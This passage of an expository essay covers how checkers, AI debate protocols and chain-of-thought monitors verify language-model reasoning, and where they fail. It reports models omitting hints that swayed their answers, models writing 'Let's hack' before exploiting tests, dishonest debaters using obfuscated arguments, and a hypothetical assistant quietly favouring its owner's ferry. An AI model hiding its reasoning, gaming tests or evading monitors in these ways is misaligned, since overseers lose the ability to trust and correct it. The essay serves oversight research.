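| Imaginary checker that shares half the mistakes | 95% | 52.5% | 30% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 21% | 6% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 56% | 51% | 79% |

The last two rows are only illustrations, since real errors aren't independent and 42% of the steps in the test were wrong, compared with 2% in the calculation. They still show how a small difference in accuracy on right steps grows over 20 steps. Gemini accepted 88% of right steps, and at that rate it would reject 92% of sound 20-step chains.

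Newer models have the same two weaknesses. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested checkers on 888 complete proofs of university and doctoral problems. GPT-5.5 accepted 78.9% of the valid proofs and rejected 73.3% of the invalid ones. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs but rejected only 37.9% of the invalid ones. Nearly all of GPT-5.5's false alarms came from strictness about harmless things, such as skipped steps that mathematicians usually leave out.

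Some of the correct rejections were also made for the wrong reasons. When Kong and colleagues required a checker's explanation to agree with the experts' too, GPT-5.5's success rate on invalid proofs fell from 73.3% to 55.1%. In October 2026, *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* reported that 20 leading models still agreed with expert graders less than the experts agreed with one another.

Asking the same model again adds little independent evidence. Kong and colleagues trained their own checker and had it read each proof eight times, accepting only those it approved every time. This raised the share of invalid proofs rejected from 77.0% to 85.0% and lowered the share of valid proofs accepted from 81.4% to 79.4%. If the readings had been independent, the checker would have rejected nearly every invalid proof but accepted only about 19% of the valid ones. The readings mostly repeated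 each other, so most proofs that passed one reading passed all eight, whether or not they were valid.

Reasoning for longer about each solution seems to work better than taking a majority vote among quick judgments. In Pandit and colleagues' tests, longer reasoning helped a small model a lot, while voting among up to 16 quick judgments hardly helped.

### Carrying doubt along the chain

A checker that reads a whole chain at once has another problem. If step 4 is wrong, the checker may still approve step 5 because it follows from step 4. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called ARES that judges each step using only the earlier claims that have passed its checks.

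ARES starts with the given claims and a probability for each. It also needs an entailment model, usually a language model, that estimates how likely it is that a set of premises implies a claim. It then runs through the chain many times. In each run:

1. It keeps or drops each given claim at random, according to the claim's probability.
2. It asks the entailment model how strongly the claims it has kept imply the next step.
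3. It keeps that step with the probability the model gave, and moves on to the following one.

The score for a step is the average of the model's estimates over all the runs. Suppose "the ship left by Wednesday" has probability 0.9, and the model gives "it reaches the port by Friday" 0.95 when the first claim is kept and 0 otherwise. The second claim then scores 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. If "the shipment is unloaded by Friday night" depends on the second claim in the same way, it scores about 0.81, whereas a checker that looked only at the last step would give it 0.95.

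The guarantee concerns the number of runs. For a chain with m derived steps, N runs are enough to bring every score within ε of its exact value, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

N ≥ ln(2m/δ) / (2ε²)

With 20 steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to 335 runs, or 6,700 questions to the entailment model. Halving ε to 0.05 raises the number of runs to 1,337.

The "exact value" is the score that ARES would reach after infinitely many runs with the same entailment model. If the model rates the step from x² = 9 to x = 3 as valid, more runs bring the score closer to a wrong number. The starting probabilities are also assumptions that someone has to supply.

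ARES did best where errors spread to later steps. On very long artificial chains, its F1 score was 90.3%, 27.6 points above the best alternative. On PRMBench, a test made by planting errors in correct mathematical solutions, it did no better than a model that read the whole chain. With GPT-4o-mini, ARES scored 64.0% and whole-chain reading scored 64.3%. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, ARES was about four points behind.

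Models' errors build up over long tasks. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) gave models arithmetic procedures of different lengths and measured how far they got before the first mistake. On average, they completed 88.8% of a 5-step procedure but only 28.4% of a 95-step one. A constant error rate of about 4% per step would give similar figures, 88.8% and 25%. The measured figures are averages over ten models, so they don't show that any one model's errors are independent, but a constant error rate is a fair first guess.

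### When nobody can find the flaw

A good enough checker could recognise the wrong steps discussed so far. Some arguments are harder to deal with because everyone involved knows there is a flaw but nobody can say where.

The problem came up in research on debate, a proposed way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two AI systems argue for different answers. One divides its claim into subclaims, the other, the critic, picks one to attack, and they repeat this until a subclaim is small enough for a human judge to decide. The judge sees only one branch of the argument, so the method relies on the critic to choose the branch with the mistake.

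In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater could defeat this kind of checking with what they called an obfuscated argument. Such an argument is too large to search and has few false steps, and neither debater knows which steps those are.

For example, let x be the product of two enormous primes. A fast test shows that x isn't prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors. The dishonest debater claims that x is prime. To support this, the debater divides the numbers from 2 to the square root of x into a million intervals and claims, for each interval, that it contains no factor of x. The reduction is valid because a number with no factor in that range is prime. Exactly one of the subclaims is false, and finding it would mean factoring x.

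This is the lottery example again, with a million tickets. If nobody has any idea where the factor is, each subclaim has an improbability of one in a million. The improbabilities add up to 1, and the conclusion is false. A judge who checks one subclaim at random will almost certainly find nothing wrong.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, because the argument looks so unlike an honest one. They were more worried by debates between people about physics, where they could build such arguments for every question they had been studying. To build one, a debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if their answer is wrong. The debater then argues that the subclaim is true and supports the answer, and repeats the process. If the answer is wrong, the debater soon has a collection of false but plausible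 claims to build on.

Honest arguments can look much the same. One had about 30 claims when less than half of it was written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a leaf claim for the honest side to win. By Adams's formula, 30 premises that are each 99% probable guarantee only that the conclusion is at least 70% probable.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust an argument only if it is either small enough for us to find a single flaw or robust enough that a few flaws wouldn't matter. A chain of thought that fits on a page is small enough, but a transcript of several hundred pieces, or a plan in which every subgoal needs its own long argument, may not be.

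### Paying for doubt instead of for flaws

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), the critic, now called the estimator, only has to say how probable each subclaim is, rather than find the false one. The other system, the prover, has to show that these probabilities are wrong.

In each round, the prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and divides the claim into subclaims. The estimator then gives probabilities for the subclaims. The protocol compares the estimator's earlier probability with the one its new answers imply. The prover gains points if the gap is in the direction it named and loses points if the gap is in the other direction. The prover then picks a subclaim for the next round. In the last round, human judgment replaces the estimator's new answers.

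Suppose a false claim has ten subclaims, exactly one of them false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator can give the main claim a probability of 0 and each subclaim 0.9. These numbers are consistent, like those for the lottery tickets, so the prover gains nothing from comparing them. If the prover picks a subclaim, it will probably be true, and the estimate of 0.9 is then only 0.1 too low. If the prover hides the flaw in the same way again, the error shrinks to about 0.01. In the older kind of debate, the critic would have to guess which subclaim was false and would be wrong nine times out of ten.

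The theorem has two halves. If an honest prover can answer every subclaim and its argument is stable (defined below), it earns an average of at least

1/ρ^(d+1)

on nearly every question, whatever the estimator does. Here d is the depth of the tree and ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to errors. In the other direction, against any prover that gives the right answer on a share a of the questions, there is an estimator that holds its average to at most

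a/ρ^(d+1) + η

where η is as small as we like, at the price of more computation for the estimator. A prover therefore earns the most by being right.

An argument is stable with sensitivity ρ if the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being judged wrongly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a drug that two thirds of studies support. Overturning a quarter of the favourable studies would produce a tie, so ρ is 4, regardless of the number of studies. If the conclusion needs all of q subclaims to be true, Adams's formula gives ρ = q, and the lottery example shows that no smaller value works.

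Stability is therefore hard to achieve for the trees in a proof assistant, where every subgoal has to hold. If the honest prover has only an unstable argument, it may lose even though it is right. The protocol treats such arguments as failures because it can't distinguish true ones from false ones. It protects against a dishonest prover whether or not the argument is stable.

The estimator's work grows in proportion to 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per claim, so each claim can have only a few. Going from two subclaims to ten multiplies that factor by about 17 million. The results hold on average over many questions and don't guarantee the verdict in any single debate. The theorem proves only that a good estimator exists. The procedure that constructs it needs the true answers, so in practice developers would have to hope that training finds one.

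The theorem's first version defined stability in a way that made the proof fail. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and they are now co-authors of the paper. The current version dates from July 2026.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest choosing how to check each part of an argument by how much the argument depends on it. Debaters could be required to prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, where a single false step would invalidate the argument, and to use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

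## What a checked chain shows about the model that wrote it

A raspberry bush has 6 clusters of 20 berries each and 67 loose berries. A pupil finds the total, 187, in the back of the book and then writes 6 × 20 = 120 and 120 + 67 = 187. Her working is correct and justifies the answer, but she didn't get the answer from it.

Checking a chain's obligations, translations and premises shows whether the chain justifies its answer, but not whether it produced the answer. Researchers call a chain faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. A faithful chain can still be a bad argument. For example, a chain that goes from x² = 9 to x = 3 omits x = −3, but it may accurately reflect how the model reached its answer.

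The pupil's working is enough if we only want to know how many berries there are, but we learn very little from it about how she will do in an exam without the book. People who oversee AI systems often want to make similar predictions about a model's behaviour, or to find out whether something in the prompt improperly influenced an answer.

### Can a type check certify faithfulness?

In *Typed Chain-of-Thought*, Perrier (2025) claims that a formal check can show how a model reasoned as well as whether it reasoned correctly. Perrier writes that a chain's successful conversion into a well-typed proof is a "strong, verifiable certificate of its computational faithfulness".

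The claim rests on the Curry–Howard correspondence, a close match between proofs and computer programs. A type specifies what kind of data a piece of code takes or returns, such as a number or a list. In the correspondence, a logical statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is a program of that type. The proof object that Rocq built for A ∧ B → B ∧ A is a small program that takes a pair, a proof of A and a proof of B, and returns the pair in the opposite order. The kernel checks the proof by checking that the program has the right type.

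Perrier's argument then goes roughly like this:

1. A well-typed program is a proof.
2. A chain that passes the type check is a well-typed program, so it is a proof of its answer.
3. Running that program would compute the answer from the premises.
4. The chain is therefore faithful to the computation that produced the answer.

Rocq and Lean depend on the well-established Curry-Howard correspondence, but a type check is only as good as a proof when the types are whole claims. Perrier's types are numbers with units, such as dollars or a count of things. The correct chain for the raspberry problem, which comes from Perrier's own worked example, passes the check. A chain with the steps 6 + 20 = 26 and 26 + 67 = 93 would also pass, because adding counts gives a count. The types rule out adding dollars to berries but not adding where we should multiply.

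A better type system would fix that problem, but the last step would still fail, because a program that computes 187 shows only one way to get 187 and the model may have used another. The pupil's working would pass any type check we could design. Perrier concedes later in the paper that the written traces may not causally drive the model, and so gives up the claim about faithfulness.

The standard for passing is also much looser than a kernel's. Perrier's relaxed standard requires only 30% of the steps to apply their rules properly, and some path from the premises to the answer. The strict standard raises this to 80% and adds tests of the units and the numbers. In one example, Joseph spends $500 in May and $60 less in June, but the chain labels the 60 as a count instead of dollars. The relaxed standard accepts the chain even though its path to the answer includes the badly typed subtraction.

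Perrier tried the method on 199 questions from GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, with GPT-5 writing the chains. The program threw out the chains that failed and took a vote among the rest.

| | Relaxed standard | Strict standard |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 69.8% | 54.3% |
| Accepted chains with the right answer | 87.2% | 91.6% |
| Rejected chains with the right answer | 40.9% | 42.4% |

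The comparison method scored 19.6%, but it had to answer without writing any steps. Much older models also improved a great deal on GSM8K when they wrote out their working, so we can't credit the whole gain to the type check. Of all the chains, accepted and rejected, 63.5% had the right answer. That suggests most of the gain came from writing steps, though the figures are hard to reconcile. Perrier reports only 35.7% for a vote among all the chains, and lists 1,200 chains, although three attempts at each of 199 questions would give 597.

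The difference between accepted and rejected chains is large, so the check seems useful for picking out right answers, but this is evidence only about correctness. Perrier tests faithfulness by comparing the typed programs with the model's chains in ordinary language, and at least half the operations match in 81% of the accepted runs. The model wrote both, so their agreement doesn't show what it computed.

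One way to make the chain produce the answer is to have the model write its reasoning as a graph of operations, which a program then runs to get the final answer, as Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026) do in *Structural Chain-of-Thought*. A model that had memorised the answer 187 could still design a graph to return it, but they found that models trained this way tended to derive their answers from the graph instead of justifying them afterwards.

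### Do models mention the hints they use?

We can't read a model's computation the way we read its chain, but we can change something in the prompt and see whether the chain mentions it. A researcher asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint almost certainly influenced it, and a faithful chain should mention the hint's influence.

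Researchers at Anthropic ran this test on two models in 2025. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Chains that left out the hint were longer than those that acknowledged it. Reinforcement learning made models use the hints more when this earned a reward, but they mentioned using them less than 2% of the time.

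Young repeated the test with 12 open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained networks. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged them in 69.7%. The rate varied from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to the size of the model. It also depended on the hint:

| What the hint claimed | How often the chain acknowledged it |
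|---|---|
| The model had given this answer before | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question listed this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Somebody had obtained this answer by unauthorised access | 79.4% |

DeepSeek-R1's rate of acknowledging hints was 74.8%, almost twice what Anthropic had found. Young thinks this is probably because his hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and his judging model, Claude Sonnet 4, used a looser standard for what counts as acknowledging a hint. Judging the same 10,276 cases a different way raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%, and the rate for one model, Qwen3.5-27B, from 68.3% to 98.9%. These percentages are therefore rough, and comparing models across studies would be a mistake.

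Someone who checks only the final answer and not the chain will miss most of these influences. A simpler keyword test found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' chains but in only 28.6% of the answers they gave the user. For GPT-OSS-120B, it found mentions in 93% of chains and in none of the answers.

All of Young's hints pointed to wrong answers, which no sound derivation could reach, so a good step checker should have found a fault somewhere. A correct hint is harder to deal with because the model can take the right answer from it, write a flawless derivation and pass every check. Young describes an earlier study, by Cornish and Rogers, in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

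Researchers can also alter the chain itself. If we change 120 to 130 in the raspberry chain and the model still answers 187, it may not have been using that line, although it may also have corrected the mistake. Young reports that results from early tests of this kind on Claude models varied widely by task. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a newer study in which altering a step stopped having any effect about 70–85% of the way through the chain. The last part of a chain may often describe an answer the model has already reached.

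### When a model needs its written steps

There is a good argument that on hard problems the chain must contribute to the answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from several leading AI laboratories and other institutions, bases this argument on the workings of transformers, the kind of network behind nearly all leading models.

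A transformer passes each token through a fixed stack of layers, and results move only up the stack. If a calculation needs more consecutive steps than the stack has layers, the model has to feed a result from near the top back in at the bottom, which it can do only by writing a token and then reading it. A long enough calculation must therefore pass through the written chain.

Korbak and colleagues call this the necessity to think out loud, and distinguish it from a propensity to do so. A model can probably add 120 and 67 without writing anything down, so writing out the sum is only a propensity, which training could change. On a problem that needs long reasoning, the model has to write the reasoning out.

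An experiment with very small models fits this picture. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, trained models on artificial school problems in which a program can check every step. They varied the steps in the training examples and then tested the models on new problems that needed 15 operations:

| Steps in the training examples | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Correct steps | 98.8% |
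| Correct steps, with the first 30% scrambled into nonsense | 74.9% |
| No steps | 24.7% |
| Steps from a different problem | 19.9% |

The models trained on steps from other problems got nearly every answer right on problems with up to four operations, even though every chain they wrote was about a different problem, so those chains can't have produced the answers. The same models mostly failed at 15 operations, which shows that the longer problems required written steps.

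But the steps didn't have to make sense to help. The models trained on partly scrambled chains also wrote partly scrambled chains, none of which passed the checker, and still did three times as well as models that wrote no steps. Korbak and colleagues had warned that the argument from layers guarantees only that useful information passes through the chain, not that people can understand it or that the chain contains all the reasoning that matters. They expect models to write readable chains by default because the models learn from human text.

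Even models trained only on correct steps became less reliable on problems longer than the ones they trained on, which had up to 15 operations. At 23 operations, 31.6% of their right answers came with an invalid chain, compared with 0.5% at 15. In about half of those invalid chains, the only error was using the wrong quantity. For example, one problem gives each manatee 21 salivary glands and each salt marsh 21 manatees, so a chain that needs the number of glands but uses the number of manatees still gets the right number. Puduppully and colleagues point out that they measured whether the chains were valid, not whether they were faithful, and that their models are far too small to tell us much about leading models.

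The leading models can also do more and more tasks without writing out their reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) says this ability already casts doubt on the future of reading chains for oversight, because fewer tasks will be hard enough to require written reasoning. New designs that let a model reason at length inside the network would further weaken the case for this kind of oversight.

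If developers train a model by rewarding steps that pass a checker, they put pressure on the chain to look right. Korbak and colleagues warn that this could make the chain a less faithful record of how the model reaches its decisions, though it might also teach the model to reason in safer ways. Rewarding only the answers avoids that pressure but can also make the chain less faithful. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites a study in which training on correct answers alone lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 percentage points without reducing accuracy.

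### Reading a chain to catch bad behaviour

A chain doesn't have to be completely faithful to be useful. Korbak and colleagues describe models that wrote "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test. A monitor could catch them by reading that line, even if the chain left out other things. Monitorability, a weaker property than faithfulness, is whether someone who reads the chain can detect the behaviour they are looking for.

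Faithfulness and monitorability need separate evidence. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied three open-weight models on two tasks. When the models looked for security flaws in code, measurements inside the network revealed information that influenced the result, but a monitor did no better than always guessing the more common outcome. In the other task, the models answered factual questions that came with a hint from an authority. A monitor could tell which answers the hint had changed, but none of seven kinds of internal analysis isolated a compact mechanism behind the change.

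*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports that monitoring can fail even when the model couldn't have reached its answer without its chain. More hopefully, *Monitorability Is Trainable* found that training a model specifically to be monitorable worked in several settings and also made its chains more faithful. It is still unknown whether the improvement would survive further training or hold up when a model tries to evade the monitor.

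### Inspecting the computation behind a step

Hint tests look only at a model's inputs and outputs. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) examined the internal computation of Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model, to see whether the computation behind a wrong step looks different from the computation behind a right one.

They first replaced one component in each layer with a transcoder, a substitute trained to produce the same output with only a few features active at a time. Some of these features have a recognisable meaning, such as multiplication. For each step of a chain, they then built a graph that traced the words the model wrote back to the features and earlier words that had influenced them most. Finally, they summarised each graph in numbers, such as how many features were active and how densely they were connected,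 and trained a classifier to predict from those numbers whether the step was correct.

The main measure is the chance that the classifier rates a random wrong step as more likely to be wrong than a random right one. Guessing would score 50%.

| Task | Computational graph | Best other method | False alarms when catching 95% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial arithmetic | 92.5% | 76.5% | 37% |
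| True-or-false logic | 75.9% | 58.8% | 79% |
| GSM8K | 70.2% | 62.6% | 80% |

The graphs contain information about errors, but a checker based on them would be unusable on ordinary word problems because it would flag four out of five correct steps as wrong. Errors also look different from one task to another. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored only 57.0% on GSM8K, worse than a simple method that needs no training. Zhao and colleagues say the method takes too much computation for practical use and present it as a scientific tool.

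In one example from Zhao and colleagues, the model had to work out 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly wrote 5 + 9 = 14, but then multiplied 7 by 14 instead of adding the other 7 first. The graph showed that a feature associated with multiplication was unusually active. When the researchers set that feature to zero and let the model continue, it wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the right answer, 147.

This is better evidence about how an answer came about than any check of the text, because changing the cause changed the step. But it is not yet a test of faithfulness. The classifier predicts whether a step is right, and the pupil's steps were right. A test of faithfulness would have to compare the written step with the graph and show that the final answer depended on that step. The graphs also describe an altered model, with transcoders in it, that only approximates the original.

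### Does it matter who wrote the proof?

For someone who cares only about the conclusion, the proof's origin may not matter. A kernel lets us accept suggestions from an untrusted guesser, and a checked proof likewise supports its theorem regardless of who wrote it or why. The theorem is true even if the model copied the proof, found it by luck, or wrote it to impress us.

The reply is right about proofs, provided that the formal statement matches what we want to prove and the check covers everything the conclusion depends on. It is weaker for ordinary reasoning, where somebody has to accept the leaf claims. If a model writes that the carrier's records show a two-day crossing and nobody looks at the records, we are trusting the model. It then matters whether the figure came from the records or from the user's remark that the goods had to arrive by Friday.

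De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *AI's Riemann “proof” is an empty triumph*, object to the reply even for mathematics. They argue that proofs have justified beliefs because people could understand and share them. Mathematicians often trust one another's results, but in principle any of them can check a proof for themselves. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis is far too long for anyone to check by reading it.

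The objection is about both belief and understanding, and it is less convincing about belief. Anyone with a large enough computer can run the checkers on the Riemann proof, so they have to trust the checkers and the machine, but not the people or the model that made the proof. Someone who reads a long proof on paper has to trust their own attention, and De Toffoli and Duede themselves say that human proofs are often incomplete and contain small mistakes.

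When a checker accepts a proof, we learn that the theorem is true but not why, and we gain no ideas to use on other problems. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) starts from David Hilbert's definition of a proof as a list of formal statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones. The definition doesn't involve a writer or a reader, so a proof that nobody understands satisfies it. According to *Reseña de «Can AI truly prove anything?»* (Alonso, 2026), Nesterov wants to call such results "merely correct" and keep the word "proved" for those that people understand.

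Understanding also helps us correct errors. *Groundwork for a Fallibilist Account of Mathematics* (De Toffoli, 2021) argues that the main function of mathematical justification is to ensure that mathematicians can correct the errors they inevitably make. A readable tree of goals helps us correct a chain of thought in the same way. If the port log turns out to be wrong, we can see which conclusions depended on it. The tree is just as useful if the model reached its answer some other way, because the reader only needs to be able to follow it.

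### What a chain can leave out

Checking every step of a chain doesn't reveal what the model left out. A model that has read about the strike in Oslo can omit it and write that the ship leaves on Wednesday and crosses in two days, and both claims will pass the check.

A fact missing from the chain may also be the reason the model gave its answer. Suppose a shipping company tells its assistant to favour the company's own ferry. A customer asks how to get goods to Oslo by Friday, and the assistant recommends that ferry. It gives the correct departure day and crossing time and adds them correctly, but it doesn't mention the instruction or a rival ferry that is cheaper and arrives on Thursday. The chain justifies the claim that the goods will arrive in time, so a checker finds no step to reject.

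The customer could look for the rival ferry, but she can't find the instruction by checking the chain more carefully. Someone with access to the assistant could test for the instruction's effect the way Young tested for hints, by removing it, asking again and seeing whether the recommendation changes.
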